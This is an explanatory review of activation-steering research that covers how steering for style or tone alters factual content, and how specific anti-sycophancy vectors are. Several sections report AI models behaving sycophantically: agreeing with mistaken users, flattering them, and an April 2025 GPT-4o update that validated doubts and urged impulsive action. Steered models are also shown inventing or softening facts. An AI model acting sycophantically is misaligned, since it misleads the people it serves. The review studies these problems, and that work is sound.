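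Diallo and colleagues describe style as a light filter over content whose facts stay the same, but they did not ask the raters about facts. Their sample texts don't fit this description. When the model described a typical family's day in the 1980s without steering, the father commuted to an office in a suit and the family ate spaghetti and meatballs. With anger at 0.2, the children wore the same clothes every day and the mother washed everything by hand, because the family couldn't afford better. With joy at 0.3, the text left out school and work, and everyone went to the park. The question has no single right answer, so these details aren't errors, but they are different claims about a typical family, and ratings of emotion and comprehensibility can't measure that difference.

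### Steering style and truth together

In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the factual accuracy of steered answers. They steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat towards the language of Shakespeare in English and of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* in Chinese. The steered model then answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A judge model, told to ignore style, decided whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score is the share of answers that are both, so a model can't score well by giving empty replies that avoid errors.

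They trace the loss of truthfulness to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In heads that respond to both style and truth, the style and truth directions overlapped more than in other heads, so pushing a head's output vector along one direction also moves it along the other.

Their method, StyliTruth, uses two kinds of contrast pairs: styled and ordinary answers with the same meaning, and true and false answers to the same question. Probes pick out the heads that best distinguish each kind. For each chosen head, the researchers subtract the activations within every pair and stack the differences in a matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds the K directions that account for most of these differences. For the style pairs, these directions span the style subspace. Where a head matters for both properties, the researchers first remove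 from the truth differences ΔAₜ everything that lies in the style subspace:

ΔA′ₜ = ΔAₜ (I − VₛVₛᵀ)

The columns of Vₛ are the K style directions. Decomposing what remains gives truth directions at right angles to all of them.

A two-dimensional example shows the limits of this protection. Suppose the style direction is (1, 0) and the truth direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the style part leaves (0, 0.8), which normalizes to a cleaned truth direction of (0, 1). A push along this cleaned direction doesn't affect style, but a push of 1 along the style direction still moves the activation by 0.6 along the original truth direction. If the model relies on that original direction, steering style still damages truth, and the separate push towards truth has to make up for it. Shen and colleagues show that styled and ordinary answers look alike in the cleaned truth subspace, but this is largely because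 they built that subspace by removing the style differences.

StyliTruth also recalculates the strength of the push at every token. Along a direction v of length 1, it adds

γg ⟨ā⁺ − a, v⟩ v

where a is the current activation and ā⁺ is the average over the styled (or truthful) examples. The weight g is larger for directions that account for more of the differences, and the operator sets γ. The inner product is the distance still to go, so with γg = 1 the rule is the clamp that Verdini and colleagues used on speaking rate. With γg = 0.5 it covers half the distance, moving a coordinate of 1 to 2 when the target is 3.

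The table compares StyliTruth with five other methods. CAA is the difference-of-means method from Rimsky and colleagues, and DRESS also steers within a style subspace. "Style" is the share of answers that a classifier assigned to the target style, and "true" is the share that were both true and informative.

| Method | Red Chamber: style (%) | Red Chamber: true (%) | Shakespeare: style (%) | Shakespeare: true (%) |
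|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 7.5 | 59.7 | 38.8 | 23.6 |
| Vector prompt | 98.8 | 22.2 | 98.8 | 8.3 |
| CAA | 96.3 | 29.2 | 81.3 | 13.9 |
| ITI | 97.5 | 9.7 | 98.8 | 19.4 |
| DRESS | 98.8 | 30.6 | 97.5 | 33.3 |
| StyliTruth | 91.3 | 50.0 | 97.5 | 38.9 |

The table has no row for the unsteered model, so it ranks the methods without showing how much truthfulness each one lost. In Chinese, LM-Steer hardly changed the style, so its 59.7% can serve as a rough baseline. Against that baseline, StyliTruth lost about 10 points and DRESS about 29. In English, every method changed the style, so none of the scores can serve as a baseline.

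The test also appears to have only 72 questions, because every truth score is a multiple of 1/72. If so, StyliTruth gave 28 truthful answers in English and DRESS gave 24, a difference that could easily be chance. In Chinese, the counts would be 36 and 22, which is more convincing, although StyliTruth also produced the target style slightly less often.

The truth directions also come from TruthfulQA, which supplies the test questions, so StyliTruth may have partly learned what scores well on TruthfulQA. Adding a push towards truth doesn't explain the whole gain, though. When Shen and colleagues kept both pushes but did not separate the subspaces, the Chinese score fell from 50.0% to 31.9%, about the level of DRESS. Testing with questions from another source would show whether the benefit extends to facts in general.

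Much of this is hard to see in the combined score, the harmonic mean of truth and style, because the style score is a product of three numbers below 1, which makes it small. In Chinese, StyliTruth's style score is 0.155 and its combined score is 0.237. If every answer had been true and informative, the combined score would have risen only to 0.268.

One sample answer meant to show StyliTruth's success is in good mock-Elizabethan English but repeats the popular myth that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat. Without the unsteered answer to the same question, readers can't tell whether the steering introduced the error or Qwen would have made it anyway.

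### One event in four tones

Steering tone should be less likely to alter facts if the prompt supplies them. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a different paper from the IndexTTS2 study, Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 221 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones: formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained. To get a steering vector for each tone, they averaged Llama 3 8B's activations for that tone, subtracted the average over all four tones, removed any component along a shared direction for positive against negative outcomes, and scaled the result to length 1.

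Each prompt stated an event and its outcome, told the model to keep both, and asked for a sentence in one tone. The steering pushed towards another tone. Du and colleagues kept the 152 of 160 prompts for which the unsteered sentence had the requested tone. GPT-4o then compared each steered sentence with four alternatives: no steering, a random direction, the wrong tone, and the opposite tone. It preferred the steered sentence for the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same pairs and did so in 569. In a separate check, 150 of the 152 steered sentences (98.7%) kept the good or bad outcome.

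This is strong evidence that the tone can change while the outcome stays the same. The push was also large, at 50 times the root mean square of the activation's coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, that is 50/64, or 78%, of the activation's length. LAION's speech model stopped producing the words correctly at 50%, so a safe strength for one model is a poor guide to a safe strength for another.

The evidence on facts is narrower, because the check covered only whether the outcome was still good or bad. A sentence that moved the event from Monday to Friday would pass. The prompt's instruction to keep the event and outcome also explains some, and perhaps most, of why the outcome stayed the same. Du and colleagues removed the shared direction from the steering vector to protect the outcome, but in Llama that direction accounts for only about a quarter of the squared difference between a typical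 positive sentence and its negative counterpart.

Two of the examples concern the same late-week project report. The version steered towards a formal tone cites poor organisation and a failure to address key requirements. In the version steered towards a casual tone, the report is "a bit disorganized" and doesn't cover everything expected. Both versions are negative and pass the check, but the casual one is milder.

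### Summaries at different strengths

A summary gives the model more to get wrong than a single sentence does, and its source text is there to check it against. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers in thirteen models. They made each vector from 100 contrast pairs and varied the strength from −5 to 5. A judge model rated 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1, with these results:

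| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The steered property isn't named, but it appears to be readability, judging by the simplicity scores. If so, readability and facts are nearly separable at moderate strengths. At a strength of −1, the text becomes far more complex, but faithfulness falls by only 0.04. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 damages the summary without making it simpler.

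Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage from sentiment steering. The model first invents facts that suit the requested sentiment, and later it repeats itself. Sentiment steering caused more invented facts than readability steering did, and larger models degraded less than small ones.

The sentiment measure may be part of the reason. One of the scorers, VADER, works largely from a list of words with positive and negative ratings. An accurate summary of a plane crash has to contain words like "crash", so it will score low in any tone. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2, out of a maximum of 1. Ordinary news probably could not average 0.79 through wording alone. A prompt that asked for positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints reached 0.27, with almost no loss of quality.

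One of the articles was about Finnair and flights over Ukraine after the loss of flight MH17. In the unsteered summary, the airline faces criticism on social media and retracts a claim that it had avoided Ukrainian airspace. In the summary steered to 1.5, Finnair earns praise for reassuring its passengers. The small model's unsteered summary is also muddled, so steering didn't cause every error, but the change from criticism to praise matches the direction of the steering.

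A larger model, Qwen3-32B, made a subtler change at a lower strength of 1. When it summarised a chat in which a man complains about his toxic work environment, it described the complaint as "work frustrations" and said he remained "engaged and open to solutions". The first phrase is true but weaker than the original, and the second adds something that wasn't in the chat.

Braun and colleagues also tried leaving a token unsteered if its activation already lay beyond that of the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the steering effect. Without a comparison at matched effect, we can't tell whether lowering the steering strength would have had the same result.

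### Styles that come with content

Some tones can't be adopted without changing the content. "The bridge may be closed" is a weaker claim than "the bridge is closed", and a writer asked to sound cautious has good reason to prefer it. A short answer also has to leave something out. Steering quite different behaviours can change the length of answers too, as a later section describes. While building their set of events, Du and colleagues tried a style aimed at decision-makers but dropped it because the texts kept including risks, priorities and next steps that weren't in the original event.

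These links don't depend on steering. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 13 qualities that prompts in 125 papers on chatbots often request, such as friendly, expert and professional. They asked eight models to reply to the same messages with and without a line such as "Please be friendly in your response". A judge model then chose which of the two replies showed a given quality more, so if it picked the reply written with the added line 50% of the time, the line made no difference to that quality. Because length sways such judgments, the researchers set the same target length for both replies and left out "concise", "detailed" and "short".

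Asking for friendliness made everyday replies seem less professional in six of the eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the friendly reply won 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism. Across all pairs of different qualities, models and settings, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. These effects often held in only one direction. For example, helpful replies seemed more outgoing, but outgoing replies seemed less helpful.

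Some of these shifts reflect real differences in content. When Cho and colleagues asked Gemma-4-E4B to be expert, its replies included mechanisms, alternatives and edge cases, and the judge rated them less efficient. Other shifts may partly reflect how the judge interprets the quality being compared. Friendly replies contained more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", and a judge may count such words against professionalism even if the advice is identical. Cho and colleagues did not score correctness, and a model made the comparisons, so their results measure that model's impressions of the replies, not the replies' factual accuracy. Human readers' impressions of different qualities are also linked, as the ratings of anger and disgust show.

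Activation steering did not undo the links between qualities. In six open models, Cho and colleagues kept the prompt for the main quality and added a steering vector to correct the unwanted shift in another. The second quality moved 19.2 points in the right direction, but the main one lost 21.9. Asking for both qualities in the prompt worked better across all eight models, with the second gaining 28.5 points and the main one losing 13.5.

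So if an answer steered to be friendlier also seems less professional, steering may not have damaged it. As with output language, the baseline should be a prompted answer, here one that is equally friendly.

### Omission, hedging and falsehood

A single accuracy score mixes changes that may belong to a tone with changes that never do. In an invented example, someone asks whether water always boils at 100 °C. The unsteered model answers:

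"At sea level, water boils at 100 °C. The boiling point drops by about 1 °C for every 300 metres you climb, so pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. A pinch of salt makes no noticeable difference."

After steering towards a casual tone, it answers:

"At sea level, water boils at 100 °C! It might boil a bit cooler higher up, so your pasta will be done sooner in the mountains."

The unsteered answer contains five claims, all of them true, which can serve as the reference.

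| Claim | In the steered answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 °C at sea level | Stated | None |
| The boiling point is lower at altitude | "Might boil a bit cooler" | Hedging |
| It drops about 1 °C per 300 metres | Missing | Omission |
| Pasta takes longer in the mountains | "Done sooner" | Falsehood |
| A pinch of salt makes no noticeable difference | Missing | Omission |

The steered answer conveys two of the five claims, one of them hedged, so its coverage is 40%. It makes three claims, one of which is false, so its error rate is 33%. A curt answer such as "At sea level, yes. Higher up, it boils at a lower temperature" also has a coverage of 40%, but it contains no errors. By coverage alone, the two answers are equal, even though the steered answer contains an error that could spoil a meal.

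Whether an omission counts as a side effect depends on the target attribute and on the question. Leaving out the salt is expected when steering for brevity, but it is a side effect when steering for cheerfulness. It is harmless here, though a similar omission could be dangerous in an answer about mixing medicines. Hedging is the goal when steering for caution, and it improves an overconfident answer, but here it casts doubt on something well established. No ordinary tone requires a false claim, such as that pasta cooks faster on a mountain, so the number of new falsehoods is the clearest measure of side effects when the target is tone.

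TruthfulQA's judgments of truth and informativeness can detect some changes in content. An omission can make an answer less informative, and a falsehood makes it untrue, but an answer with a hedged claim may still be judged both true and informative. The check on outcomes by Du and colleagues would detect only a falsehood that turned good news into bad or the reverse.

Some changes are hard to classify. If the steered answer had dropped "at sea level" and said only that water boils at 100 °C, it would have omitted a condition, but the remaining sentence would be false in Denver. A sensible rule is to judge each claim as a reader would understand it, and so to count this one as false.

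Added claims also need checking, but the reference list can't contain them. A tone that makes answers longer creates more chances for error, so an evaluator would report errors per claim as well as per answer. The baseline would be a prompted answer that is equally casual and long. If the prompted answers leave out the salt just as often but get the pasta right, the omission comes with the casual tone, while the pasta error comes from the steering.

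## Testing a specificity check on output language before using it on sycophancy

In the boiling-water example, an evaluator could judge the casual tone without knowing whether the pasta advice was right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts justify, so an evaluator has to know the facts to judge whether a "yes" is sycophantic. This makes a new test of steering hard to interpret if researchers try it on sycophancy first. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) applied the same kind of test to a steering vector against sycophancy and to vectors for easier targets, including output language.

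### Agreement, flattery and deference

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. Agreeing with this user is sycophantic, whereas agreeing with a user who says 6 is correct. Praising the user is a second form of sycophancy, which can accompany either answer.

Sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested, and found that people sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. Sycophancy became a public safety issue in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to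 act on impulse.

Some deference to the user is useful. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats this deference as one case of models revising their answers in response to new information, which goes wrong when they give an unsupported claim too much weight. The paper warns that reducing sycophancy could make models less responsive to context in general, a serious side effect that a sycophancy score alone would not reveal.

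### Whether another vector would do as much

Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 80% of the time, and a steering vector disrupts it so badly that it answers at random. Agreement drops to 50%, so sycophancy appears to fall by 30 percentage points, although the vector has nothing to do with sycophancy. To rule this out, a researcher has to check whether other vectors would reduce agreement by as much.

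Luo and colleagues call this attribution specificity, which is different from having few side effects. Even if only one vector reduces sycophancy, it could also make the model rude, and many vectors could reduce sycophancy with equally few side effects.

The comparison is fair only if every vector disturbs the model to the same degree. Luo and colleagues measure the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

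KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the unsteered model gives to a token x, q(x) is the probability after steering, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If steering changes none of the probabilities, the KL divergence is 0. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and steering changes their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

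Luo and colleagues allowed roughly that much disturbance. They ran each vector on neutral prompts unrelated to the target, compared the steered and unsteered probabilities over 16 tokens, and adjusted the steering strength until the average KL divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. They did not look at sycophancy scores during this step, so they could not tune the strength to get the result they wanted.

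Giving all the vectors the same length would be simpler but less fair, because a model reacts strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. For small edits of strength c along a vector v,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one vector as for another, the first needs only half the strength to cause the same disturbance.

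This comparison holds one side effect constant, the change in answers to neutral prompts, and measures how well each vector steers. The WER limit used to choose layers for emotion works similarly. The vectors are matched only on prompts like those in the neutral set, so they may still change answers to other prompts by different amounts.

### Three kinds of comparison vector

Random vectors are the easiest controls to beat. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Many random vectors also point into parts of the space that the model rarely uses, so Luo and colleagues drew a second group of controls from the top eight principal components of the activations.

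The third group comes from the contrast pairs themselves. If dᵢ is the positive example's activation minus the negative one's in pair i, the steering vector is, as usual, the average of the dᵢ. To make a flipped-pair vector, the researchers toss a coin for every pair and swap the two examples if it lands tails:

v_flip = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The flipped-pair vectors come from the same texts by the same recipe, but their labels are meaningless.

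Luo and colleagues set two requirements before they saw the results. The vector's average effect must exceed that of nearly all the vectors in each group. Its effect at about the fifth percentile of the test questions must also exceed theirs, which guards against a vector that helps on average but backfires on some questions. To pass the complete test, a vector must meet both requirements against all three groups, with p below 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons.

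### French passes, detoxification passes once

The rules are so strict that a failure might only mean that nothing can pass. Luo and colleagues therefore used a positive control, a case in which the test should succeed. They steered a model to continue English text in French, because steering can strongly change output language. They added detoxification, which makes text less abusive, as a harder case. Each test used 512 items and 999 vectors per comparison group.

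| Model | Target | Average effect | Effect near the bottom (26th lowest of 512) | Complete test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Passed |
| | Detoxification | 1.12 | −0.285 | Not passed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.534 | Passed |
| | Detoxification | 2.65 | 0.611 | Passed |

French steering passed the specificity check in both models. In Qwen3-14B it had a large effect even on items near the bottom of the range. Detoxification in DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a larger average effect than French but a smaller lead over the comparison vectors (0.88, compared with 2.81 for French), so the size of an effect doesn't show how distinctive it is.

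All three passes are fragile. The flipped-pair comparison assumes that, if the labels meant nothing, either example in a pair would be equally likely to count as the positive one. Luo and colleagues allowed for a slight departure from this assumption, using a bias limit of Γ = 1.10, and none of the three results still passed. They don't define Γ, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives its usual meaning for paired data, in which the chance that a given example counts as the positive one lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). If they follow that usage, a chance of 52.4% instead of 50% could be enough to undo the passes.

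### The anti-sycophancy vector

Luo and colleagues tested the anti-sycophancy vector first. They then ran the French and detoxification study, with its plan fixed in advance, to find out whether anything could pass the specificity check.

The sycophancy test used Qwen3-14B, steered at layer 28, on 128 questions with two possible answers each. The score is the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw numbers the model converts into probabilities. Steering shifted the score by an average of 4.23 in favour of the non-sycophantic answer, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 69. The table compares this shift with the shifts from 320 vectors of each kind.

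| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of their effects | Number matching or beating 4.23 | Corrected p | Share with cosine above 0.5 to the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Main components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Flipped pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The average effect passes the test against the first two groups but narrowly fails against the third, the flipped-pair vectors. Four of those vectors matched the average effect. If only two had, p would have been 0.0094 there too.

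Steering clearly failed the second requirement. The seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions was −1.5, so steering pushed the model noticeably towards the sycophantic answer on at least seven questions. This result failed against all three groups, and about 97% of the vectors in one group did at least as well. The comparison may be unfair to effective vectors, though, because a strong vector can produce some large losses along with large gains, whereas a weak one changes every answer only a little. Luo and colleagues did not establish how good a vector has to be to pass this requirement, and they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for specificity rather than as evidence against it.

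### What random flipping leaves behind

The flipped-pair result needs similar care, because many of those vectors are partial copies of the original. Suppose each of the 128 differences dᵢ has 3 units in a direction common to all pairs and 4 units in a direction of its own. Averaging keeps the common part at 3 and shrinks the individual parts to 4/√128, or about 0.35.

If the researchers flip the pairs at random, an exact split of 64 and 64 is unusual, and 70 kept and 58 flipped is a typical result. The common part then cancels in all but 12 pairs, which leaves 12 × 3/128, or about 0.28, while the individual parts still average about 0.35. That 0.28 is small next to the original 3, but the researchers then scale the vector up until it causes the standard disturbance, so only its direction matters. Its cosine with the original vector is about 0.6, or about −0.6 if 58 pairs are kept and 70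 flipped.

Using more pairs does not help, because the leftover and the individual parts shrink at the same rate. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the direction of the steering vector and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is the fraction of a typical difference that lies along the common direction, 3/5 in the example. For the anti-sycophancy pairs it is 0.61, and the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.58. The more consistent the contrast pairs are, the more closely the flipped vectors resemble the original or its reverse.

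All four vectors that matched the anti-sycophancy vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. Because they are near copies, their results don't show that unrelated vectors would work equally well. The similarity doesn't make the p-value wrong, though, because the test's validity depends on the coin-toss assumption, not on the cosines.

Unlike the sycophancy test, the French test flipped exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, which would completely cancel the common part in the example above. Balanced flipping probably produced vectors less like the original, which would make the test easier to pass. The French test also had four times as many items. Its success shows that this type of test can be passed, but not that the sycophancy version could have been.

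Luo and colleagues also pooled all 960 comparison vectors to see how much of the original effect remains as the direction changes:

| Average cosine with the anti-sycophancy vector | Effect, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect clearly depends on direction, because reversing the anti-sycophancy vector reverses it. But a vector at right angles to it still produces over a quarter of the effect, and one more than 70 degrees away produces about three quarters. The anti-sycophancy vector did better than every group average in this table, but many other directions also work. This analysis came after the main results and covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

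### From answer scores to answers

A score can change a lot without changing the model's answers. Luo and colleagues built new vectors from a fact-checking dataset and tested them on 1,024 fresh claims. The logit difference rose by 0.37 in Qwen3-14B but fell by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B. Neither Gemma-3-27B nor DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed the test. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

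In the new contrast pairs, every wanted answer began with "No" and every unwanted one with "Yes", so these vectors may partly encode a preference for saying no. When Luo and colleagues also tested cases where the user was right, three of four results looked like general opposition to the user, which the next section examines.

Three people then read the models' free-form replies on 64 facts. With steering, DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17.2 percentage points more often. Qwen3-14B, which had scored better on forced choices, did so only 1.6 points more often, which is well within chance. Nearly all the replies reached the 64-token limit, so longer answers might differ. A judge model labelled the same replies, but it agreed too poorly with the human raters for Luo and colleagues to rely on it.

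### The same controls on seven behaviours

A later study, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), used similar controls on a wider range of behaviours. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj first chose layers and steering strengths that kept the loss of general ability within limits, which left 109 settings to test. At each setting, Raj used 20 control vectors of each kind for comparison.

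The steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of random vectors of the same length in 105 of the 109 settings. It beat the same percentile of random vectors with the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts in 92 settings, and of flipped-pair vectors in 79. In Llama 3.1 8B, it beat the flipped-pair vectors in only 17 of 32 settings. Each group had only 20 vectors, so these are rough counts rather than significance tests, but the flipped-pair vectors were again the hardest to beat.

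On average, Raj's comparison vectors had almost no effect, whereas the random vectors in *SteerCheck* had about a quarter of the real vector's effect. This may be because the two studies were designed differently. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, so a general drift towards disagreement, for example, would count as a gain in one direction and a loss in the other. *SteerCheck*'s main figure covers only steering away from sycophancy, where such a drift adds to the score.

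Random vectors can also be too weak a comparison when the target is a task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal length for different tasks. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 and no other exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, well above a random vector's 0.18 but below the 0.61 to 0.67 of three vectors meant for something else.

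There is also a mathematical reason to expect many vectors to work. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that small changes in some directions don't affect a model's output, so adding such a direction to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect. Across two models and five traits, adding random directions at right angles to the steering vector made a negligible difference on average. They also report two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 whose outputs scored about the same. That result is weaker evidence, because two vectors that both had very little effect would also score about the same.

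### Vectors for rival targets

Random and flipped-pair vectors can't show whether a vector acts on its target or on something broader that includes it. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes a competing-target test for this, which compares the vector with one built the same way for a rival target.

Their rivals are Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The vectors come from the difference between a model's activations when it has to apply one of these frameworks and when it only has to give a decision with reasons. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applies each framework. The test then asks how much the target's own vector raises the target's score compared with the rival's vector:

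Spec(t) = Yₜ(vₜ) − Yₜ(v_rival)

Yₜ(v) is the score for framework t when v steers the model. Xu and Sun average the result over both frameworks and treat anything reliably below 1/12 (about 0.083) as too small to be useful.

In one example, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating must choose between following school policy and faking evidence. Without steering, OLMo-3-7B, an open model, scores 0.83 on both frameworks. Instructing it to reason as a Kantian changes the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. With either steering vector, both scores stay at 0.83, so the test result is 0.

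The pattern held across eight new situations in three models. Naming or defining a framework in the prompt separated the two scores by 0.74 to 0.98. For the steering vectors, the average difference had an upper bound of at most 0.05. At the larger of two strengths, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical text in 5% to 31% of cases, a result that doesn't depend on a judge. Results for the main type of vector were similar in another 24 situations.

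This first experiment used weak steering, with vectors a sixth to a half as long as the average activation difference, and no vector raised its own framework's score enough to count as useful. Two vectors that have little effect will look interchangeable, so the stronger evidence comes from a further test at the full length of that difference and at twice that length, with a pair of tones for comparison.

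| Pair of vectors | Length | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian and utilitarian | Natural | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | Double | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Optimistic and pessimistic | Natural | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| | Double | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

When the vectors are doubled in length, the tone vectors clearly pass in all three models, while the ethical vectors exceed 1/12 only in OLMo-3-7B. In that model, both ethical vectors lower the utilitarian score, though the Kantian one lowers it more, and answer quality falls below the limit Xu and Sun set. Calling the two ethical vectors "interchangeable" is a slight exaggeration here, but neither produces answers that follow the framework it is named after.

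The contrast pairs explain most of this. Unlike a neutral instruction, an instruction to apply Kantian ethics both requests an ethical framework and specifies which one. The two ethical vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.90, while the tone vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5. The ethical vectors' shared component closely resembles the vector for a request to apply some unnamed framework. Steering with only the component that distinguishes the frameworks works better. At higher strengths, it produces 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting before the answers deteriorate too far.

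The scores are less certain than the geometry. A second judge model put the prompts and the main vectors in the same classes as the first, but the two judges' Kantian scores correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34).

A natural comparison for an anti-sycophancy vector would be a vector that makes the model contradict the user regardless of the facts. If both raised the model's score with mistaken users equally, there would be no evidence that the anti-sycophancy vector makes the model correct errors rather than simply disagree, even if it had outperformed every random vector.

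## Agreement with opinions and agreement with facts

A vector that makes a model contradict every user would do well on most tests of sycophancy, because those tests contain only claims that the model should reject. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, also tests claims that the model should accept. The user states a view in one conversation and the opposite view in another, and Buchan measures agreement with each. A model is deferring to the user if it agrees both that cats make better pets than dogs and that dogs make better pets than cats. But if a model agrees that the Earth is round and rejects the claim that it is flat, its agreement is factually correct, and steering against sycophancy should not reduce that agreement. Buchan measures these two kinds of agreement separately, although the model says "yes" in both cases.

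### Three hypotheses and twenty-five topics

Buchan considers three things that an anti-sycophancy vector might do:

| Hypothesis | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to sycophancy | Falls sharply | Stays the same |
| Uniform disagreement | Falls | Falls equally |
| Non-specific but structured | Falls | Falls by a different amount |

Under the third hypothesis, the vector pushes towards "no" in general, but some kinds of agreement give way more easily than others.

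The test uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a 4-bit version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. It covers 25 topics with two stances each. Six are matters of taste, such as tea or coffee. Seven are matters of opinion, such as remote work, on which training may have given the model a preference. Six are "soft facts", which involve common misconceptions such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. The last six are "hard facts" with a clear scientific consensus.

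The prompt describes the model as a friend having a casual conversation, includes the user's view, and instructs the model to answer YES or NO and then explain. Buchan ran each stance 20 times with random sampling. A program classified the replies by looking first for YES or NO at the start, then for those words in the next few sentences, then for phrases such as "I totally agree". It could not classify 4% of the replies.

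The steering vector is a difference of means at layer 8, taken at the last token before the reply. It points from agreement towards disagreement. Buchan computed it from some of the topics and kept others for testing. The main results use a strength of α = 2. At α = 4, about a third or more of the replies were unusable.

### A large fall and a smaller one

Without steering, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time on seven topics, which Buchan classes as sycophantic. Five are matters of taste, and the other two are classical versus pop music and whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. Testing only one side can make a preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but only 15.8% of the time that films are better, so it mostly favours books whatever the user says.

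With steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2%, and agreement with well-established facts fell by 14.3% from 95.7%. If these are relative changes, agreement ended at about 10% and 82%. The vector is not specific to sycophancy, because it also made the model less likely to affirm true statements. Buchan also rules out uniform disagreement, because agreement fell by such different amounts from similar baselines, and settles on the third hypothesis. Buchan tried a random vector on some of the items, and the gap between the two falls was only 7.3 points, compared with 74.6 for the real vector.

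The same paper gives a 20% fall for true facts. That figure covers all six hard facts, whose baselines average 88.9%. The 95.7% is the average of five of them, without the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted only 55% of the time. Dropping it makes the baselines comparable, but it also removes the fact that steering seems to have hit hardest. The two averages together imply that agreement with it fell to below 20%. (The 93.2% is harder to reproduce. The listed rates for the seven sycophantic topics average 89.9%, which doesn't alter the comparison.)

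### Why the false side hides the damage

Here are the baselines and changes for all four kinds of topic. For factual topics, stance A is the popular misconception or the false claim, and stance B is its opposite.

| Kind of topic | Stance A, baseline | Change | Stance B, baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 95.0% | −92% | 78.5% | −75% |
| Other opinions | 78.2% | −65% | 38.9% | −25% |
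| Soft facts | 28.1% | −24% | 47.9% | −20% |
| Hard facts | 0.9% | none | 88.9% | −20% |

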